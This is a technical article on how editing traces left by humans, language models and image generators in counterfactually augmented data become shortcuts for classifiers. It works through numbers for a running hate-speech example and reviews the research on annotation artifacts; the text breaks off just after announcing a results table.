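# Editing artifacts as shortcuts in counterfactually augmented training data

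## Counterfactual pairs and the traces an editor leaves

Counterfactually augmented data is training data for a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as comments or photographs. It contains counterfactual pairs, each made up of an original example and a version that somebody has edited to change its label while changing as little else as possible. For example, an editor might turn a negative film review into a positive one, or remove the racket from a photograph of a tennis player. The two versions differ in the target concept, which is the property the classifier should detect. In these examples, that property is the reviewer's opinion or the presence of a racket. A classifier trained on both versions, with opposite labels, should learn to rely on the target concept and little else.

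The editor that makes the change may be a person, a fixed rule, a language model or an image generator, and each leaves its own regularities in the data. For example, one editor may also correct spelling, while another may smear the background where it removed an object. An editing trace is any such regularity that is not part of the target concept. If the trace correlates with the label, a classifier can learn the trace instead of the concept.

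### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails where people use the classifier. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One network recognized cows on grassland but missed them in unusual places because it relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

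Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it scores a network on its labels and not on how it arrives at them. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual optimization methods also favor simple functions. A test set from the same source doesn't expose the problem either, since grass predicts cows there too.

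Some shortcuts come from the world and some from the way people collect data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a classifier for land birds and water birds. Water birds spend more time in front of water, so that correlation exists in the world. But if only the water bird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label exists only in the dataset. An editing trace is like the signature because it also comes from how the data was made.

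Counterfactual pairs are supposed to break spurious correlations between words and labels. In a set of film reviews, the word "horror" may lean negative even though it only names a genre. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to change the word, so it appears once with each label and the pair gives no evidence linking it to either. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) interprets this causally, with the editor simulating the review that would have existed if the writer had held the opposite opinion and everything else had stayed the same. The method depends on everything else staying the same. Only the differences within a pair can carry information about the label, so a model may learn the changes an editor makes out of habit instead of the concept.

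### The first large test

The standard reference for the method is *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers hired crowd workers and told them to edit each text so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

One task was sentiment analysis on IMDb film reviews. Workers made positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. This is called two-way editing, whereas one-way editing changes examples of only one label. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept 1,707 originals with one revision each for training. The other task was natural language inference on the SNLI dataset. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Workers revised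 one of the two sentences and left the other unchanged, once for each of the other two labels.

The researchers trained several kinds of model on original reviews, on revised ones, and on both. The table covers three: a support vector machine (SVM) that weighs individual words, a small recurrent network (Bi-LSTM), and BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Each cell shows accuracy in percent on original reviews, then on revised ones.

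| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

Models trained only on original reviews or only on revised ones did badly on the other kind, with BERT showing the smallest drop. Training on both kinds removed most of the drop. Compared with training on the same number of originals, it lowered the SVM's and BERT's scores on original reviews by between one and two points and raised the Bi-LSTM's by about one.

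Natural language inference showed the same pattern. BERT, after training on about 1,700 original sentence pairs, scored 72.2% on originals and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Adding all the revisions to the training data raised those scores to 73.5% and 64.6%. The researchers also ran a partial-input test, which withholds information the task requires to see whether a classifier can still predict the label. A Bi-LSTM trained only on the hypotheses of the full SNLI training set got 69.0% right, against 34.7% for always guessing the most common label. When it was trained only on the hypotheses of the revised pairs, its accuracy fell to 32.4%. The same hypothesis often appears with different labels in those pairs, so the hypothesis alone is little help in predicting the label.

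When a model is trained only on original reviews or only on revised ones, the method predicts much of its failure on the other kind. A model that has learned to count "horror" as negative will go wrong on revisions, where the word leans positive, and a model trained on revisions makes the reverse mistake. But this does not explain why the SVM reached 91.2% when trained and tested on revisions, and only 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The gap is smaller for BERT, at about three points. The topics and the amount of data were the same, but opinion was easier to detect in the revised reviews. The most likely reason is that an editor whose job is to flip a review makes the new opinion obvious. The words that workers most often inserted to make a review positive include "great", "best" and "amazing". These words do express sentiment, but people who write reviews unprompted use a wider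 vocabulary to express their opinions, and revised text seems to have different statistics from ordinary reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish edited examples from untouched ones. BERT did so correctly for 77.3% of reviews, where guessing gives 50%. On the natural language inference data, the models did little or no better than guessing.

In a balanced two-way design, E alone doesn't predict the label, since half of the edited reviews are positive and half negative. But E can form a joint cue with other content, meaning that the combination predicts the label even if neither part does alone. For example, "horror" leans negative in original reviews and positive in edited ones, so a model that can tell the two kinds apart can use the word to predict the label. The researchers worried about something close to this, and the 77.3% shows only that the cue was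 available. Their results on outside data are somewhat reassuring. They also tested on Amazon and Yelp reviews that nobody had edited, where a model that depended on the joint cue should have done no better than a model trained on originals. BERT trained on both originals and edits did do better, scoring 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp. It therefore learned something besides the cue, though it may have learned the cue as well.

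In the same experiment, two workers revised each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. The instruction to make "no unnecessary changes" still leaves editors many choices, which they can make by habit.

### Machines take over the editing

Workers spent about five minutes on each review and were paid 65 cents per revision, so researchers looked for something cheaper. *CoBA* (2025) describes a general move from human-written counterfactuals to automatic ones. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller language models. *iFlip* (2026) returns to IMDb and SNLI, using open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters as editors. The instructions have hardly changed from those the crowd workers followed in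 2019. The prompt in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) tells a language model to edit the premise minimally to reach a given label and leave the hypothesis alone.

Image generators do the same editing for pictures. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a generator alters an image and a "teacher", either a person or another model, decides whether to use the result. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) adds failed edits, in which the generator changed only irrelevant features, to the training set under the image's original label.

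Automating the edits changes the traces they leave as well as their price. The 2019 datasets contain the work of 518 people, whose quirks partly average out, whereas a single model with a single prompt repeats the same quirks thousands of times. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used a numerical measure of meaning to track how essays changed under revision. They found that people revising their own essays moved them in many different directions, while language models moved essays in a common direction even when told to make minimal edits.

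### A running example

Suppose a team wants to detect hateful comments on a website. It takes a collection of hateful comments, asks a language model to rewrite each one as harmless, and adds the rewrites to its training data under the label "harmless". People have good reasons to choose this one-way editing. Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, did much the same with memes. They used GPT-4o-mini to replace hateful captions with neutral ones and Gemini 2.0 Flash to redraw the pictures, which produced 2,479 harmless counterparts. They made none in the other direction because they did not want to create new hateful content. In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), crowd workers likewise turned sexist messages into non-sexist ones and never the reverse.

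Here is an invented pair.

Original (hateful): "migrants are vermin, dont let them anywhere near are schools!!"

Rewrite (harmless): "Migrants are valued members of our community, and it's important that they feel welcome at our schools."

| Original | Rewrite | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "vermin" | "valued members of our community" | wanted |
| "dont let them anywhere near" | "they feel welcome at" | wanted |
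| "are schools" | "our schools" | trace: corrected spelling |
| no capital, two exclamation marks | capital letter, one period | trace: tidied punctuation |
| nothing | "it's important that" | trace: stock phrase |
| 10 words | 17 words | trace: greater length |

A closer edit would have been "migrants are neighbors, dont keep them away from are schools!!" It is just as harmless and keeps the original's rough spelling and punctuation, but a language model is unlikely to write it unless explicitly prompted to keep the errors.

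Every edited comment in this team's data is harmless, so tidy prose becomes evidence of harmlessness. The strength of that evidence depends on the rest of the training set. The team could try to weaken the link with neutral edits, in which the same language model rewrites comments without changing the target concept, so that some hateful comments become tidy too. It could also edit in both directions, but that would not be enough if the model left a direction-specific trace, one that depends on the label the editor was asked to produce. For example, rewrites toward "harmless" might be long and courteous, and rewrites toward "hateful" short. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, where they edit cues such as gender and leave the label alone. For one of their methods, they assume an ideal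 editor, whose versions of a text do not differ systematically in length, fluency or phrasing. They warn that a real editor may need only a small substitution in one direction and a longer, clumsier rewrite in the other.

If most hateful comments on the site are untidy, the classifier will catch those, and its average accuracy can stay high despite the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is more revealing because it measures accuracy on the combination of label and background condition that the classifier handles worst, which here would probably be hateful comments in tidy prose.

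### Three failures that look alike

If the team's classifier disappoints on real comments, the editing may be to blame in at least three ways.

The classifier may rely on traces of editing. If so, it can let a hateful comment through because the comment is neatly written or was run through a writing assistant, and an edit that makes a comment no more or less hateful can be enough to change the prediction.

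Incomplete edits cause a different failure because they change only some of the features that make up the target concept. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from inference. The premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the editor changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking" to create a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have created one. But if the editor only ever changes the verb, the number stays the same within every pair while the label flips, so the classifier treats the number as irrelevant, like "horror" in the film reviews.

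Joshi and He prove that this can be worse than no augmentation. They use a linear model with meaningful and spurious features, and scale the total strength of the meaningful ones to 1. If the features that the editor changes account for less than about 0.77 of that total (measured by squared length), the model trained with the edits makes larger errors than the model trained without them on test data where the spurious features no longer track the label. The exact threshold depends on their simplifying assumptions and should not be applied to real text, but the mechanism should still hold there. If our language model always replaces a slur and leaves insinuation alone, the classifier may learn slurs and miss insinuation, whether or not the comment is tidy.

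The remaining failure comes from off-target changes, which the editor makes in addition to the one requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied these in *RATE* using reward models, which score text for quality. They filled a film review with typos and asked GPT-4o to change only whether it began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole rise came from correcting the typos.

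Corrected typos are a borderline case, because an off-target change that recurs in every rewrite is also an editing trace. Off-target changes pose a separate danger when they alter something that matters in its own right. If the language model removes criticism of immigration policy along with the hatred in each comment, the classifier may learn that such criticism is hateful and flag people who object to a policy without insulting anybody. Neutral edits would help stop the classifier from relying on tidy prose, but they would do little to stop it from flagging those critics. They also wouldn't help it detect the insinuations it never learned to recognize.

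## When an editing trace can predict the label

How well an editing trace predicts the label depends on which examples the editor changed. The figures below assume a classifier that is given the edited flag E, which is 1 for an edited comment and 0 for an untouched one. A real classifier has only imperfect signs of editing, such as tidy punctuation, and will usually gain less from them than the figures suggest.

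### One-way editing

Suppose the team from the running example starts with 1,000 hateful comments and has a language model rewrite each one as harmless. The training set then contains 2,000 comments. Every unedited comment is hateful and every edited one is harmless, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on this set using only the flag that marks whether a comment was edited, without learning anything about hatred.

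An imperfect sign of editing can still predict the label well. If tidy punctuation appears in 80% of the rewrites and 10% of the untouched comments, the rule "tidy means harmless" labels 85% of the comments correctly.

Most teams would also include some harmless comments that nobody edited, which weakens the cue without removing it. With 500 of these, the flag gives the right label for 2,000 of 2,500 comments, or 80%, while always guessing "harmless" gives 60%. With 1,000 of them, both methods score 67%, but the flag is still informative because every edited comment is harmless, whereas an untouched comment is as likely to be hateful as not. Training usually rewards a classifier for the probability it gives to the correct label, and knowing the flag reduces the average uncertainty about the label from 0.92 bits to 0.67, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

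### Two-way editing and the joint cue

Now suppose the team starts with 500 hateful and 500 harmless comments and has the language model rewrite each one to flip its label. Half of the originals and half of the edited comments are then hateful, so a flag marking which comments were edited predicts the label with only 50% accuracy.

But the comments also differ in topic. Suppose 450 of the 500 hateful originals mention migrants, and only 50 of the 500 harmless ones do. If the language model flips the attitude and keeps the topic, the counts are as follows.

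| Comments | Hateful | Harmless | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, mention migrants | 450 | 50 | hateful |
| Untouched, no mention | 50 | 450 | harmless |
| Edited, mention migrants | 50 | 450 | harmless |
| Edited, no mention | 450 | 50 | hateful |

Of the 1,000 comments that mention migrants, 500 are hateful, so the mention alone also gives 50%. But a classifier that uses both the flag and the mention, which together form the joint cue, can make the best guess in each row and be right for 1,800 of the 2,000 comments, or 90%. Its guesses follow an "exclusive or" rule, under which a comment is labeled hateful if it mentions migrants or is edited, but not both.

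The rule is 90% accurate because a mention of migrants predicts the label with 90% accuracy among the originals. The correlation reverses in the edited half, as it does for "horror" in the film reviews, so a classifier that can tell the halves apart can use it equally well in both. On a real website, where nobody has edited the comments, the rule becomes "comments that mention migrants are hateful", which is the association that the pairs should have broken. The classifier would apply the opposite rule to comments that merely look edited, so it would label a neatly written attack on migrants as harmless.

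The joint cue becomes less accurate if the classifier sometimes mistakes edited comments for untouched ones. On the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, BERT told edited from original text with 77.3% accuracy. If the classifier here did equally well, and its mistakes were unrelated to the label or the topic, the joint cue would predict the label with about 72% accuracy.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, construct a tiny sentiment dataset with the same structure. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can label every example correctly by memorizing the word pairs. It would then probably misread "not very good". A model could also label these examples correctly by understanding negation. The joint cue in the table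 is purely a shortcut, because no comparable understanding links migrants to whether a text has gone through a language model.

The correlation reverses because every edit changes the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) prove that edits to a biased dataset must change the label half of the time if no single feature is to predict the label in the edited examples. The exception is when the edits change the feature every time, which is impractical for words. The proof assumes that the features, the edits and the label changes are independent of one another, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for human edits. Still, the result fits two datasets they examined. In BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits changed the answer a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions was a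 statistically significant predictor of the answer. Edits to IMDb reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals.

This advice has limits in the running example. If the language model flips the label of half of the comments and rewrites the other half without changing theirs, the mention no longer predicts the label among the edited comments. But it still predicts the label correctly for 90% of the untouched comments, and so for 70% of the whole dataset. Knowing the flag as well doesn't improve on that 70%. The edits have therefore removed the joint cue but restored the original bias, since the mention alone predicts the label again.

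### Traces that depend on the direction of the edit

Even when comments are edited in both directions, a trace left by edits in only one direction can predict the label, regardless of topic. Suppose the language model puts "it's important that" into 400 of its 500 rewrites toward "harmless", and the phrase appears nowhere else. A classifier that labels comments with the phrase harmless and all others hateful is right on 1,400 of the 2,000 comments (70%), and on 90% of the edited ones.

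The damage is greater if rewrites in both directions are recognizable. A classifier could then label all 1,000 edited comments correctly from their traces. The absence of a trace would identify the remaining comments as unedited, and the classifier could label 900 of those correctly by whether they mention migrants. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, which is higher than the joint cue gives.

Flipping more comments wouldn't help, because each new rewrite would also carry a trace of the direction in which its label was flipped. Neutral edits, which keep the label, would help only if they left the same traces as the flips. This would be difficult with a language model that always makes comments courteous when it rewrites them as "harmless", because it would also have to make some hateful comments equally courteous while keeping them hateful.

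### Why adding synthetic data leaves a dependence

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove a general result about adding synthetic images to a biased dataset. Their generator creates new images instead of editing old ones, but the counting is the same. Let Y be the label, B a background condition such as land or water, and G a variable that records whether an image is real or synthetic. Their Theorem 1 assumes that two classes in the real data have opposite majorities, as when most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Then for every possible way of adding synthetic images,

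P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

In other words, the label still depends on the pair formed by the background and the source of the image.

Adding synthetic images can't make the label independent of the combination of background and whether an image is real or synthetic, because the real images keep their bias. Suppose 950 real landbirds are pictured on land and 50 on water, and the reverse for waterbirds. Independence would require real pictures on land to make up the same share of both classes, so the landbird class would have to be 19 times as large as the waterbird class. For real pictures on water, the waterbird class would have to be 19 times as large as the landbird class. Synthetic images can change the class sizes, but no sizes satisfy both conditions.

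Qraitem and colleagues illustrate the problem using a common remedy, generating images until every combination of bird and background is equally frequent. With the numbers above, this takes 900 synthetic landbirds on water and 900 synthetic waterbirds on land. The background alone now predicts the label with only 50% accuracy. But all synthetic birds on water are landbirds, while 95% of the real birds on water are waterbirds. A classifier that can tell real images from synthetic ones can therefore label 3,700 of the 3,800 images correctly, or 97%, using only that distinction and the background.

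Another remedy is to add a synthetic set that is itself balanced, for example with 450 images of each combination. The synthetic images then carry no misleading correlation, but the background alone still predicts 74% of the labels in the combined set. With 4,500 synthetic images of each combination, this falls to 54.5%. However, a classifier that can tell real images from synthetic ones can still apply the background rule to just the real images, which are the only kind it will be used on.

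The theorem holds more widely than its wording suggests, because any dependence within the real data is enough. For example, the argument still works if 90% of hateful comments and 60% of harmless ones mention migrants, even though the majorities are not opposite. But the theorem doesn't establish how strong the dependence is or whether a classifier can detect G. If synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones, the first remedy would work perfectly.

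### Dropping, reweighting or editing the real examples

The proof assumes that the number of real examples in each group is fixed. A team can avoid the result by changing those numbers, but doing so has a drawback.

The team could drop real examples. In the running example, it would keep 50 untouched comments from each combination of label and topic, and flip those. All eight cells of the table would then contain 50 comments, and neither the flag nor the mention would predict the label, alone or together, but the team would have discarded 80% of its data. *When More is Less* (2023) describes a related case in which researchers combined data from two hospitals and balanced how common the disease was in each. This often improved performance on the worst group, but in many cases a model trained on one hospital's data still did better. Lost data was part of the problem, since balancing helped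 more consistently when the researchers kept the dataset's size fixed.

Reweighting keeps all the data. If each comment in the four small cells counts nine times, all eight cells carry equal weight. The 2,000 comments then carry about as much information as 720 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. Reweighting fails if a cell is empty, as in the first waterbird remedy, which produces no synthetic landbirds on land. In experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, methods that balanced or reweighted training by background and source helped, but less than training on the synthetic and real images in separate stages.

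Dropping and reweighting also require the team to know which content matters. Mentions of migrants may be an obvious candidate, but any word that is more common in hateful comments can form a joint cue with the flag. Ten such words, together with the flag and the label, give 4,096 cells, and there are only 2,000 comments. Balancing every combination wouldn't work either because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky point out, a model can't learn anything from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label.

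The team could also pass every real comment through the editor, replacing each original with a neutral edit and adding a flipped version. Every training example would then have E = 1, so the flag could not predict the label. The theorem would no longer apply, because no real examples would remain. The approach works as long as neutral edits and flips look alike. If flips tend to be longer or clumsier, the classifier can learn to recognize them and use "flipped or not" in place of the flag. Traces specific to one direction of editing would also remain, and the classifier would have to work on unedited comments after seeing none in training.

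### Which cues a network uses

The calculations so far show what a classifier could exploit. Whether it does so also depends on how easily it can extract each cue.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with features of different complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one dataset, a single cut was enough for the simple feature, while the classes alternated along each complex feature, so separating them took several cuts. Every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

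The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In a further test, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex ones 100% of the time. The networks still used the simple one, and scored about 95% on new data when they could have scored 100%. These datasets are artificial, and the contrast between simple and complex is sharper than in most real data. But they show that a network can rely on a simple cue even when doing so lowers its accuracy on data like its training set.

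Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied both in synthetic data and compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier. When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and weak in linear ones.

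They also derive a formula for the trade-off in a simple two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ is the distance of each class from the midpoint, which increases with predictivity. In their setup, μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the weaker feature would need about five times the scale to outweigh the stronger one. This factor is rough because the derivation relies on several approximations.

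Repeating a feature throughout the input has the same effect as increasing its scale. This makes editing traces a concern, because corrected spelling and punctuation can appear throughout a comment, while an insinuation may depend on a single phrase. In images, Hermann and colleagues found that a network preferred the larger of two shapes even when the larger one was less predictive. On pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its color improved recognition of birds in unusual places. A generator that redraws a whole picture probably leaves a more available trace than one that repaints a small patch.

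What a language model learned in pretraining may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, which found that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easy it is to extract after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides. Pretraining data includes a great deal of both careful and careless writing, so pretrained models may well represent the difference already. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a related effect in classifiers built on top of an existing network. When an easy and a hard feature were both highly predictive, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one, even if the network had learned both.

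Predictivity and availability are not fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two in one condition. They write α for the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and β for the strength of a feature. In their model, the network learns the spurious feature first if

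β(spurious) × (2α − 1) > β(core).

The table applies this condition to the cues above, taking hatefulness as the core feature.

| Cue | Agreement with label | How strong the cue must be, relative to hatefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, one-way editing | 100% | more than 1 times |
| Joint cue, two-way editing | 90% | more than 1.25 times |
| "It's important that", two-way editing | 70% | more than 2.5 times |
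| Flag, two-way editing | 50% | no strength is enough |

The condition comes from a simplified network and describes only early training, so a network may still learn the concept later. The condition also takes the strength of each cue as given. This assumption matters most for the joint cue, because a combination of features is usually harder to extract than a single feature.

### How hard the joint cue is to learn

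A linear model can't use the joint cue in the table. Logistic regression, for instance, gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. Since neither the flag nor the mention predicts the label alone, the model would give both a weight of zero.

Neural networks can learn combinations, but they tend to learn them later. *Position* (2026) describes work by Refinetti and colleagues, who found that networks first learn how the classes differ in their averages, and only then how they differ in the way features vary together. In the table, hateful and harmless comments have the same averages, since half of each are edited and half mention migrants. The classes differ in the correlation between being edited and mentioning migrants, which is −0.8 among hateful comments and +0.8 among harmless ones. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025)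 cites similar findings that deep Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, typically learn simple interactions before more complex ones. Networks should therefore learn a one-way flag more quickly than a joint cue.

A network that learns the exclusive or later in training can still learn it. The exclusive or is the smallest parity function, meaning a function that depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained Transformers and simpler networks on much harder parities. From 8,000 examples, both kinds reliably learned a parity of eight bits hidden among sixteen. A network should therefore be able to learn a parity of two bits if it can detect them. Detecting the flag is the bigger difficulty, because a classifier has to infer it from the style of the text. Noise in the input needn't prevent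 a network from learning a parity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped input bits during training and found that Transformers could still learn a parity of four bits among twenty, though many training runs failed. With most other functions they tested, the Transformers learned something simpler than the true rule. Parity is a special case because the true rule remains the best one even when the input is noisy.

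The amount of data also matters, and more is not always safer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the length of the rule plus the length needed to encode its errors, and only the second part grows with the number of examples. With little data, a simple shortcut gives the shortest total. With more data, the shortest total comes from a more complex rule based on the real concept. With still more, the learner may switch to a rule that first infers which environment an example comes from and then uses the correlations that hold there. If the environments are "edited" and "untouched", that rule can exploit the joint cue.

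The last switch happens when the number of comments reaches the extra bits needed to describe the more complex rule divided by the bits it saves per comment. If using the joint cue takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per comment, the switch happens at 50,000 comments. The joint cue saves nothing if the classifier can already detect hatefulness perfectly, but when comments are ambiguous or merely insinuating, the flag and the topic can help predict the label. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of digits with added colors and watermarks, and report that networks moved between features in the order it predicts.

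Balancing the data may not remove the cue from a network's representations either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) examined what language models still represent after training on balanced data. Some spurious features, such as word overlap between two sentences, remained as easy to extract as before or became easier. The paper's explanation is that these features combine with others to predict the label. The edited flag in a two-way design is such a feature. It predicts the label only in combination with other features, so training may preserve it in a network that has learned the combination.

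## Traces that people and language models leave in text

Natural language inference data can reveal a writer's habits because the label should depend on two sentences, and the writer supplies only one. In SNLI, each premise is a caption from the photo site Flickr. Crowd workers read the caption and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that was definitely false, and one that might be true, labeled "neutral". Every premise therefore appears with all three labels, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing unless the workers wrote differently for each label.

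### What crowd workers gave away

The people who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI worded them differently depending on the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses, using counts of words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

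The workers seem to have found a quick method for each label. To write something true, they made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an "animal" or a beach into "outdoors". To write something that might be true, they added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a purpose for the action. To write something false, they used "nobody" or "no", or described the people as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Length also varied with the label, with a median of nine words for neutral hypotheses, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

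Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. The true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one described puppies running "to catch a stick", and the false one described the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutrality.

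In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this partial-input test on ten datasets. Their classifier reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. Some such gains come from knowledge about the world rather than a writer's habits. In one dataset, for example, the classifier could correctly label "experts were sentient" as true and "the campaign was sentient" as false.

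Looking only at single words also understates how well wording predicts the label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. For example, 85% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. About a third of the training examples contain a pattern that occurs with one label more than 80% of the time.

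Models that read both sentences appear to have used these cues as well. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set according to whether their hypothesis-only classifier got each example right. Of three models that read both sentences, the best scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so reliance on the cues may not explain the whole gap. Deleting the examples that the cues give away is not a simple fix, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" would make the word evidence for the other two labels.

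### The same instructions given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the exercise with language models as the writers. They took a third of SNLI's training premises and gave them to GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, along with the instructions that the crowd workers had received, worked example included. Each model produced hypotheses for about 134,000 training pairs. (A fourth model, PaLM 2, made too many labeling errors, so they dropped it.)

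The labels were mostly right. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of the labels in the human data. The models' hypotheses shared few words with those the workers had written for the same captions, so the models were not copying SNLI verbatim.

But the labels were far easier to guess from the models' text. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 72% accuracy on the human text, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. A much simpler classifier, using only ten words, exceeded 60% on each model's text but on the human text was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

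The table gives the most frequent give-away word for each label, counting only words that appear with that label at least 80% of the time. The number of occurrences is in brackets.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | "Humans" (128) | "tall" (418) | "sleeping" (1,747) |
| Llama 2 | "person" (22,264) | "Someone" (4,092) | "celebrity" (2,359) |
| Mistral | "There" (16,707) | "be" (5,154) | "The" (38,491) |
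| GPT-4 | "person" (11,764) | "to" (7,087) | "swimming" (16,281) |

People and language models used similar strategies, but the models repeated theirs much more often. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it produced. The phrase is a sensible way to contradict a caption about hiking, and no reader would object to it in any single pair.

Mistral's text closely follows the examples in its instructions. The example of a true caption began with "There", and the example of a false one began with "The". In Mistral's text, "There" indicates entailment 99% of the time and "The" indicates contradiction 81% of the time. "Sitting" and "couch", which also appeared in the example of a false caption, indicate contradiction too.

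The comparison somewhat favors SNLI. Many people wrote its hypotheses, while a single model wrote those in each of the other datasets, and a single crowd worker who wrote 134,000 hypotheses might have become just as repetitive. The workers were also told not to reuse sentences, which a model can't avoid deliberately when it sees only one caption at a time. Proebsting and Poliak also tried only one prompt. These points affect how much of the repetition can be attributed to the models themselves, but they matter less to someone building a dataset, who is also likely to use one model with one prompt.

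*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives reason to doubt that a builder could dilute the traces by using several language models. It reports, in percent, how well a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on one writer's text did on another's.

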